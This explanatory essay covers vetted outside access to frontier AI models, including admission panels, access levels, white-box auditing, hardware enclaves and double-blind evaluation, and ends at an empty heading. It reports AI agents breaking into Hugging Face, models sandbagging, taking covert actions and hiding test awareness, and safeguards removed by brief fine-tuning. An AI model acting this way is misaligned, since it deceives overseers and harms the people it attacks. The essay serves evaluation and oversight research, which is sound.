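# Vetted outside access to frontier AI models: secure research enclaves and independent admission panels

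## What mediated access is and who controls it

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly sell use of them over the internet and keep the files that contain them private, so an outsider who wants to study a model closely needs an arrangement with the company. Mediated access, called "structured access" in much of the literature, is an arrangement that limits who may use a model, how they may use it and what they may take away. The main alternative is open release, in which the developer (the company that trained the model) publishes the file for anyone to download.

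Suppose a researcher suspects that a closed model can write working attacks on the software that runs power stations, but gives worse answers whenever a question looks like a test. She asks it for such attacks and gets weak ones. The model may lack the ability, or it may be performing below its ability because the request looked like a test. She can't find out which by asking more questions of the same kind, so she needs to examine the model's internals.

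A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it without the developer. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from its weights each time it processes a piece of text, so they differ with every input. A researcher could compare the activations on questions that look like tests with those on questions that don't. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights. If fine-tuning on a few dozen solved problems made the model suddenly expert, the researcher would have good reason to think it already had the skill, since so little training could hardly have taught it.

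Her usual access, through an API (application programming interface), allows very little of this. Her program sends text to a model on the developer's servers and gets the reply back. She normally can't see the model's activations, and where the API offers fine-tuning, the developer decides what training to accept.

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, notes in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to examine whether a system discriminates unlawfully. For dangerous abilities, it quotes a commenter's more demanding standard that auditors should be able to do whatever a thief could do with stolen weights. A thief could fine-tune the model, so a test without fine-tuning may understate the danger.

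### Open release and its price

If the developer had published the weights, the researcher could run her test this afternoon without asking anybody, but so could a colleague who doubts her result or somebody who wants the attacks.

Once people have copied the file, the developer can't take it back. Even if the developer withdraws it from the original site, those people can still share their copies or retrain the model to remove its safety measures. If the researcher's test then confirms her suspicion, the dangerous model will already have spread.

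When a developer keeps a model closed, only the people it lets in can check the model closely. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane argues that outsiders who cannot study a model cannot gain the deep understanding needed to make it safe, but that open publication gives the developer no way to know what people do with it. He connects this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects have become apparent, they are already irreversible. A developer that keeps control of the model can at least narrow or withdraw access when it learns of problems.

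### Shevlane's proposal

The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane's 2022 book chapter *Structured Access*. At the time, debate about responsible publication in AI mostly concerned which information to share, such as the weights, the code or the description of a method. Shevlane starts from the premise that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the file, and they can use the model to write essays or sort social media posts. Publishing the file gives people both, whereas offering the model through an interface lets them use the tool without getting the information.

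Shevlane argues that publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest can't limit people to good uses. They either have too little to use the model at all or enough to do anything with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and therefore published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could either get no text out of it or find substitute code online and have the complete working model.

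Structured access, as he defines it, combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as output filters, and others are procedures, such as vetting users or cutting off those who break the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly, since they screen each order and customers never get the printing machine.

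The chapter's main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which approved users reached through an API under rules that OpenAI could enforce and revise. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-2, in stages, starting with the smaller versions because it believed they were less open to misuse. That wasn't mediated access, because OpenAI gave away the model files and had no control over what people did with them afterwards.

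Shevlane writes mostly about customers and less about researchers, but he recognizes that the details a safety researcher wants to inspect may also help someone rebuild the model. He suggests two ways to handle this. The researcher could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the model, and the developer would send back the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers a deeper interface if they promise not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. In his summary, Shevlane compares uploading code to privacy-preserving research on health records, and adds that developers could offer earlier versions of a model from partway through training so that outsiders could follow how an ability emerged.

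Uploading keeps the weights safe, but the researcher in the power-station case has to trust that the developer ran her tool on the model she asked about, unaltered, and sent back everything it produced. With the deeper interface, the developer has to do more of the trusting. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a later study based on interviews and a literature review, found that lack of access to relevant models frequently limits research and that the access required varies greatly between research areas. It concluded that developers' interfaces for researchers should reflect this.

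One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which has products to sell and answers to few people for its decisions about access. Shevlane raises this objection himself and gives two replies. The first is that structured access can be part of a wider system of governance. Governments could require a minimum of access for outside researchers, or a central hub could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. The second is that open release spreads less power than people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it as she likes but has no say over how anyone else uses it. The weak also don't necessarily gain most from a freely available technology. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy but still mainly help the police.

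The second reply is a decent argument about *use* but a much weaker one about checking. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can attack a power station needs exactly the freedom that open release would give her, but no power over other users. So the argument about checking depends almost entirely on the reply about governance, which describes institutions that somebody would still have to build.

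### Two things called an enclave

Proposals for deeper research access often speak of an "enclave", and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

A researcher enclave for AI follows an older practice from official statistics. Census and tax offices hold records on individuals that economists and health researchers would like to study but that the offices may not hand out. For decades, the offices have let approved researchers analyze these records in a secure room or on a locked-down server, where they cannot copy them. Before a table or chart leaves, staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person. In an AI enclave, the protected material is the model's weights. Admitted researchers work on the model inside a controlled computing environment, and an egress review determines which results may leave.

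Chip designers use "enclave" to mean a processor feature that encrypts a running program's memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot see what the program is doing. Intel popularized the term with a feature it built into its processors from 2015. Hardware enclaves can usually also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running.

A researcher enclave protects the owner of the data or model from the visiting researcher, and a developer can build one with ordinary servers, a locked door and a reviewer. A hardware enclave protects whoever supplies the program or data from whoever runs the computer. This is useful when the researcher has secrets too, such as test questions that she doesn't want the developer to see and train on. Attestation also addresses her concern about whether the developer ran the right software. Engineers can put one type of enclave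 inside the other, but neither type determines which researchers get access.

### Five decisions

Any arrangement for mediated access has to settle five matters. In late 2026 the most developed arrangements are for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The terms of these arrangements show fairly well who decides what.

1. Who gets in. The developer decides: Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.
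2. What they can reach, meaning which models, internal values, documents and staff. The developer decides after negotiation: under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, this nonprofit lab may ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI rules on each request.
3. What they can do there, from asking questions to running their own code or retraining the model. The developer decides by agreeing the scope; Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models that OpenAI makes available.
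4. What may leave. The developer has the upper hand because it supplies the equipment: Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's devices, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a similar set-up for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.
5. What may go into print. Control is divided: Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, Reuters reports, while OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars any published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

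Under open release, whoever downloads the weights controls all five. Under mediated access, any one of them can stop the power-station study. The developer may admit the researcher but give her only text outputs, which leaves her where she began. It may show her activations but forbid fine-tuning. She may run both tests and find the ability, but have to leave the underlying data behind, so no other laboratory can check her analysis. Or her report may be published with its conclusion intact but the supporting evidence redacted.

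Developers have reasons for keeping these decisions. NTIA warns that outside access could expose trade secrets, the controls that prevent misuse, and people's private data, and it concludes that somebody has to vet researchers and limit what they see. That doesn't have to be the developer. Shevlane had already suggested "a trusted and neutral third party", though for deciding which applications of a model to permit. His central hub would have gone further, since a body that hosts the models could control most of the five decisions. An independent admission panel is a smaller change. It would decide which researchers and projects get access, and the developer could not appoint its members or overrule them.

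Some evidence suggests that control over admission also affects what evaluators write. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Even without a contract clause, an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next invitation has a reason to write cautiously. A panel that issued the invitations might remove part of that reason, but a developer required to admit an evaluator could still decide how much else to provide.

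Evaluators' own demands have mostly concerned the terms of their work rather than who selects them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and heads of evaluation organisations, calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, editorial control and protection against retaliation. It asks companies to rely on evaluators that are independent of them, but lets the companies choose which ones. A panel with power over admission alone would take that choice away from companies and leave the terms of the work unchanged.

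An independent panel could decide which researchers are admitted while the developer still controls what they can access, do, take out and publish. Whether this would be enough to preserve real scrutiny of closed models depends largely on what weakens outside findings now. Moving admission to a panel addresses the cause if the main problem is that developers pick agreeable evaluators, or that evaluators soften their reports to be invited back. But if the main problem is limited access and heavy redaction, even the most independent researchers a panel could admit would face the same limits.

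## What researchers can do with open weights, an API or mediated access

An admitted researcher's depth of access to a model determines what she can find out about it. Evaluators usually describe this access as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

### What each depth can answer

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. An evaluator can use it to test whether a model that ranks job applicants scores women lower than men with the same record, because the outputs contain everything she needs and she can improve her estimate by sending more applications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the auditor sees the same behaviour that users will. But black-box access rarely reveals why a model failed, which the researcher with the power-station question needs to know.

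Black-box access can include much more than customers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts several extras as black-box, including the model's chain of thought (the working text it writes before its answer), versions saved earlier in training, a "helpful-only" version that the developer never trained to refuse, and a switch for the filters that screen inputs and outputs. With a helpful-only version, the researcher could at least check whether refusal training explains the weak attacks.

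Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of the model's internal values and change the model in some ways. She may see log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was under the model, so she can estimate how often it would answer correctly without having to sample thousands of replies. She may also read some activations and fine-tune the model on her own data, so the power-station researcher could now test for a hidden ability. She still couldn't establish that the model had underperformed because it suspected a test, since she would have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changed.

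White-box access lets her do this. She can read and change every activation, compute gradients (how much the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly) and write her own training objective. She could look for a pattern of activations that accompanies test-like questions, suppress it and ask for the attacks again. If the attacks improved, she would have good evidence for her explanation. She still wouldn't know whether the model had learned them from documents that the developer meant to filter out, or whether the developer's staff had already seen the same result without disclosing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category for such questions, "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and internal evaluation results.

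### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator's position by how much access to the model, information about it, and time the evaluator has. The information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, and the developer's own evaluations and safety measures. A developer can disclose each of these sparingly or fully. A developer disclosing little about its internal evaluations may offer only an assurance, such as OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Full disclosure includes complete reports and transcripts.

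Evaluators with three weeks or less mostly run the tests they already have, because they don't have time to design new ones for the model. If a test breaks, they may not be able to run it again. More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. A complete description of the training data won't help much with finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), and an evaluator who gets full activations for only four days will barely have started using them.

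From these three things Charnock and colleagues build three Access Levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, helpful-only versions and filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, list and performance of safety measures | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
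| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities and control over sampling | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, and custom training objectives | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

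The last column refers to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the Code must have qualified outside evaluators assess such models. The Code exempts them if the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort.

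The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practice, and the mapping in the table is Charnock and colleagues' own reading. They treat AL1 as the minimum. That may be too lenient, since under the Code's recitals appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which would be AL2 on the same mapping. The Code's definition of "best practice" is also somewhat circular, because it depends on what developers accept among themselves, so giving outsiders little access would qualify if every developer did it. The 20 business days are firmer because the number is in the Code, although that period is described there as appropriate only for most evaluations.

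Readers of the Code also disagree about who is covered by its more generous access provisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, outside evaluators receive activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safety measures. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) applies much the same list to the developer's in-house teams and calls on governments to issue guidance that would give outsiders the same level of access. On either reading, the developer has to provide this access only "as appropriate".

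### What evaluators have had

In 2025, the access that outside evaluators got fell short even of AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the Code. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so some private arrangements may have given evaluators more access.

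Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach", citing mostly old evidence. OpenAI offered fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities in 2023. More recently, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked and where they were known to fail. It's hard to disagree with the conclusion, since developers have already provided most of AL2 at one time or another.

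Investigators of serious incidents haven't necessarily had more access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. The assessors since embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI should see much more, but there are very few of them.

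Developers' own staff have far better access. They can work with a new model before anyone outside sees it, turn off its safeguards and fine-tune it. Some models never reach the general public in full. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 would go first to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software very many people depend on. This gap matters to outside researchers because they want both to study the strongest models and to use them in their own research. An evaluation agreement may let a few organisations study these models, but it does nothing for a university safety group that wants the best available model to help write and run its experiments.

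Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever a developer's internal tests relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else works as well. This parity rule would cover new techniques without anyone having to update a list of required access. However, it would require the least access from developers that do the least internal testing, and outsiders can only invoke it if they know what the internal teams used.

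### Whether depth changes the findings

Deeper access matters only if evaluators who have it find things that others miss. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case that they do. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Auditors who could inspect a model's internals or fine-tune it had many more ways to look for such problems. The paper also suggests that developers could offer this access through an interface or on their own premises, without handing over the weights.

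A year later, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly tested part of this argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models that had supposedly lost the knowledge. They then tried to recover it in eleven ways. Five changed only the input, for example by searching for a string of text that would unlock the answers. Six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

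The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After unlearning with the best of the eight methods, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised this only to 28%, so an evaluator who could change only the input would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%. Some of the input attacks were stronger than anything a true black-box evaluator could run, because they used the model's gradients to choose the text.

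On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an attack that most of the team couldn't see beforehand, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples. One unlearning method mostly resisted it, but its models struggled to write fluently.

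Every model in the experiment derived from one small Llama, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. Also, customers of a closed model can't tamper with it, so an ability that appears only after fine-tuning may be out of their reach. Che and colleagues answer that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what some still unknown prompt might unlock, and their comparison with the held-out attacks supports this fairly well. Fine-tuning is also the right test for a model that someone might steal or that its developer plans to publish.

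*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) supports the same conclusion for models that underperform on purpose. Black-box detection failed, but training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability. Methods that read the activations looked promising but were hard to trust.

Apollo argues for white-box access for a different reason, which is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit from the access it asks for, but its figures are worth taking seriously. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who can only send prompts can't run either experiment,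 because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Evaluators who had only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness. Anthropic made this measurement itself, and outside researchers cannot repeat it without access to the activations.

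Goyal and colleagues give reasons to doubt that deeper access is always better. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model it could access. Some auditors had to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced their error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditors were reasonably large, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Other auditors had to catch a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction, they did no better than chance, however many queries they had. They improved substantially only with access to internal values.

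In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors could detect lies told by four open language models. They scored auditors by the chance that they would find a random lie more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. Those with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and the same layer scored 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing on average. A developer nervous about exposing its whole model could apparently give auditors the activations from one layer with little loss in their ability to detect lies.

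But those scores were for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds, the average score of even the auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access lowered the scores. An evaluator with excellent access could therefore confidently report that a model isn't lying and be wrong. The fairness and manipulation experiments used toy classifiers with five inputs, so their exact numbers mean little for frontier models, but the differences between the tasks are plausible. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that white-box methods often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but that a full search of a very large model is expensive and an adversary can design a backdoor to evade it.

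The depth of access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the question. A researcher studying discrimination may learn more from a large allowance of free queries than from any activations. For finding hidden abilities, fine-tuning a model is probably more useful than inspecting its internals, while work on test awareness requires both reading and changing activations. A programme that offers every project the same access would give some researchers more than they can use and leave others unable to do their work.

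### What researchers do with open weights

Under open release, nobody has to settle any of this in advance. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for CSET by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), examined what researchers do when they have the weights. It reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open models, and kept the 258 that needed the weights (242 without duplicates).

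About 67% of these papers fine-tuned a model, 27% examined a model's internals, 27% compressed a model to run on less hardware, and 16% modified a model in other ways, for instance to handle longer texts. About 8% did continued pretraining (further general training on large amounts of text), and about 8% combined parts of different models. Three papers measured how models ran on particular hardware. The eighth use, prompting, doesn't require access to the weights.

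Researchers used the closed models in far fewer ways. Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which prompted the model and none of which fine-tuned it. In a separate search, they found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models through the API. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and reported little more than whether the errors were shrinking, so researchers couldn't see what had changed inside the model.

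Miller and colleagues discarded papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages describe only research that needed weights. The comparison also depends on what developers had chosen to sell through their APIs. A developer could allow much more inside a controlled environment, where admitted researchers might be able to do most of the work in the 258 papers. They could not test how a model runs on somebody's phone, because that requires putting the model on the phone.

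### What open release gives that access programmes don't

Even a generous programme has to approve researchers before they start. With open weights, a critic whom the developer dislikes can start at once, and so can a student whose idea would look foolish on an application. In one of the papers that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers made images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time, in some cases breaking its safety guardrails. A developer might not have agreed to that study. About 38% of the papers in the sample had authors at Chinese organisations, and an American developer seems unlikely to let many of those researchers work on the internals of its best model.

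Published weights also remain available. Miller and colleagues point out that when a developer retires a closed model, nobody can replicate the findings based on it. One group that tested GPT-4's mathematical abilities through the ChatGPT website couldn't find out which version it was using. A researcher who works with an open model can name the exact file, and a sceptic in another country can run the same analysis on the same weights ten years later. An access programme should preserve old versions too, but outsiders would depend on the host to keep them, maintain the software and grant access.

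Researchers who download open weights still do not get the developer's internal test results and cannot question its staff. None of the models in the CSET sample came with its pretraining data. Researchers also get the weights only once the model is public, whereas an embedded assessor can see a dangerous result while the developer still has time to act on it.

The main drawback of open release is that the developer loses control of the model. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe in *Beyond the Binary*, the developer can neither recall the weights nor stop people from training out the safeguards. Che and colleagues' experiments show how little training that takes, since the 16 steps that help an evaluator find suppressed biology knowledge would help a malicious user just as well. They also tested models that various groups had trained to refuse harmful requests, and found all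 the safety training methods vulnerable to tampering.

Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people who fine-tuned a model for innocent purposes accidentally weakened its safety training, sometimes without standard tests detecting it. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway. Özcan and colleagues concede that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. Releasing weights is irreversible, but that may matter little for a model that can't do much harm.

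### Open models as stand-ins

One compromise is to keep the most capable models closed and let researchers study the open ones, which works well for developing methods. Che and colleagues did all their experiments on an open model, and Goyal and colleagues also used one for their experiments on lies. An evaluator can practise a technique on Llama before applying it to a closed model that she may have access to for only a week.

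A stand-in provides much weaker evidence about a particular closed model, partly because open models are less capable. Özcan and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. There was still a clear gap in September 2026. That month Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3, about a fifth lower, for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open model, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. If the power-station researcher finds that the best open model can't write working attacks, she has learned very little about whether the best closed one can.

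Closing the gap wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because models of similar ability can differ inside. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma when limited to the models' replies. Full access to the internals added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Gemma. An evaluator who had worked only with Gemma would have badly underestimated how much access she needed for Mistral's model. Findings about either are weak evidence about Claude or GPT-6, which have different training and safeguards that no outsider can fully inspect. A developer's claims about its own product also have to be tested on that product.

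### Opening models by tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access to models rather than a choice between open and closed. Developers would release a model's weights only after a rigorous risk assessment gave credible evidence that the risks were manageable, and more dangerous models would stay under tighter restrictions. If applied sensibly, this would preserve most of the research value of open weights at the lower tiers, where most academic work could continue as it does now.

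No agreed standard exists for sorting models into tiers. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Sorting also requires testing of a kind that developers have been slow to allow. To judge whether a model is safe to publish, testers must try to strip out its safeguards, because some users will do so as soon as it is released. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering attacks.

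A developer could run these tests itself, but it would then be the only judge of whether its model was safe enough to release. To check that decision, outsiders need to fine-tune the model and examine its internals while the weights are still private. Even a model whose weights are eventually published would therefore need a period of mediated access first.

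## How a hardware enclave tests a model while both sides keep their secrets

The power-station researcher needs to keep her test questions secret from the developer, and a few of them may describe weaknesses in real control systems. The developer can read any questions she sends through an API. She could keep them private by running the test on her own machines, but the developer would then have to give her the model's weights, which it most wants to protect. This conflict doesn't arise with an open model, because its weights are already public.

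Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. They write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ for what the owner needs from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ as the evaluator's equivalents. The problem is mutual when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private:

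$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The left-hand condition holds whenever an evaluator needs weights, activations or details of the architecture. The right-hand condition is less obvious. It holds because the developer wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch what she sends, even though the developer doesn't need to read her test questions.

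Test questions that leak into a model's training data can ruin the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found that leaked questions inflate scores, especially in larger models. Leaks can be accidental, since logged prompts can end up in the next training set. Developers can promise not to log anything, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify the promise. For the same reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set away from commercial APIs.

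Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. People who can't see a test also have to trust whoever wrote it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, raises this problem about private benchmarks in general. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a separate body could accredit evaluators. Accreditation would give the public some assurance that evaluators are competent, but people would still have to trust questions they can't see.

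### How an enclave proves what it is running

Suppose the researcher rents a server from a cloud company she doesn't trust. The company could read her data, or run a different program from the one she asked for and send back made-up results. A hardware enclave is designed to prevent both. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

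The chip keeps data private by creating a separate encryption key each time an enclave starts and encrypting everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The cloud company's software, including the host machine's operating system, never has these keys.

The enclave proves which program is running through a process called measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it, producing the attestation.

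The researcher checks the report before she sends any questions. She traces the signature back to the manufacturer and looks for a random number she sent a moment earlier, because an old report copied from an honest machine wouldn't contain it. Then she compares the hashes with the ones she expects. She sets up her connection using a public key in the report, which the enclave generated when it started, so her questions go to the enclave she has just checked and not to another machine with a valid report.

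She still needs to know where the expected hashes come from. A matching hash confirms which program the machine is running, but not what that program does. She could read the published source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files. Reproducible builds remove those differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same hash. She can compile it herself or rely on someone she trusts to do it. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose the change by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

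A genuine attestation doesn't make a program safe, because the report can be accurate even if the program copies her data to an outside server. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could also change the software after the chip has signed the report. Engineers therefore build enclaves with a modified operating system that has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and they remove or restrict the applications' ability to send messages out.

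AI models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with TDX, Intel's enclave feature for its main processors. Nvidia's GPU starts in a confidential mode, in which the hardware encrypts the link between the GPU and the main processor. The GPU produces its own attestation report and releases the session keys only after the whole chain of reports passes the check.

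### Adding a second party with secrets

A double-blind test has to protect two parties from each other, whereas the enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them can start an enclave running a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Both read the program and check the attestation before sending their balances.

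The millionaires can do this because the program contains no secrets, but the code used in a model evaluation often contains some. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal what she is looking for. Each side wants to hide its own code and has good reason to refuse code from the other side that it can't read.

The proposed solution hides parts of the code and limits what those parts can do. Even a secret program is built from elementary operations that nobody considers secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which open-source libraries like PyTorch and JAX supply. A developer can therefore black out portions of its inference code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those portions use only operations on an approved list. No operation on the list can send data over a network or write it anywhere from which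 it would leave the enclave. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't leak her questions, even though she can't read it.

The same method protects the developer less well. If only the evaluator receives the results, hidden inference code that is limited to arithmetic cannot send her questions back to the developer. But the output of hidden evaluation code goes to the evaluator, so if that code could read the weights, it could use simple arithmetic to disguise some of them as test results. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's list should also exclude operations that could leak the developer's intellectual property, but they don't explain how to identify them. This matters little for a question-and-answer test, because the evaluator's code needs access only to the answers, but it matters much more for research on a model's internals.

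Limits on the results could help prevent leaks. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, part of the documentation for the software used in both pilots below, mentions releasing only aggregate figures, or capping how much a series of results may reveal in total. The software doesn't offer these limits by default, so unless the parties write their own, somebody has to spot a leak by reading the code.

### The seven steps

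OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing data without getting a copy of it. Its open-source software, PySyft, runs a double-blind evaluation in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers her questions and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, for instance at a cloud provider, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
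3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its asset, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format. The other party uses it to write and try out code.
5. Both upload their real assets and code, with any secret portions blacked out.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with an attestation that the hidden portions keep to the approved list, and decides whether to approve it.
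7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever of them they chose beforehand.

The sixth step lets either party stop any test. This protects the evaluator from code she doesn't trust, but it also lets the developer refuse any test it doesn't like. A panel that could overrule the developer on admission would therefore need this rule changed as well.

### The 2024 pilot

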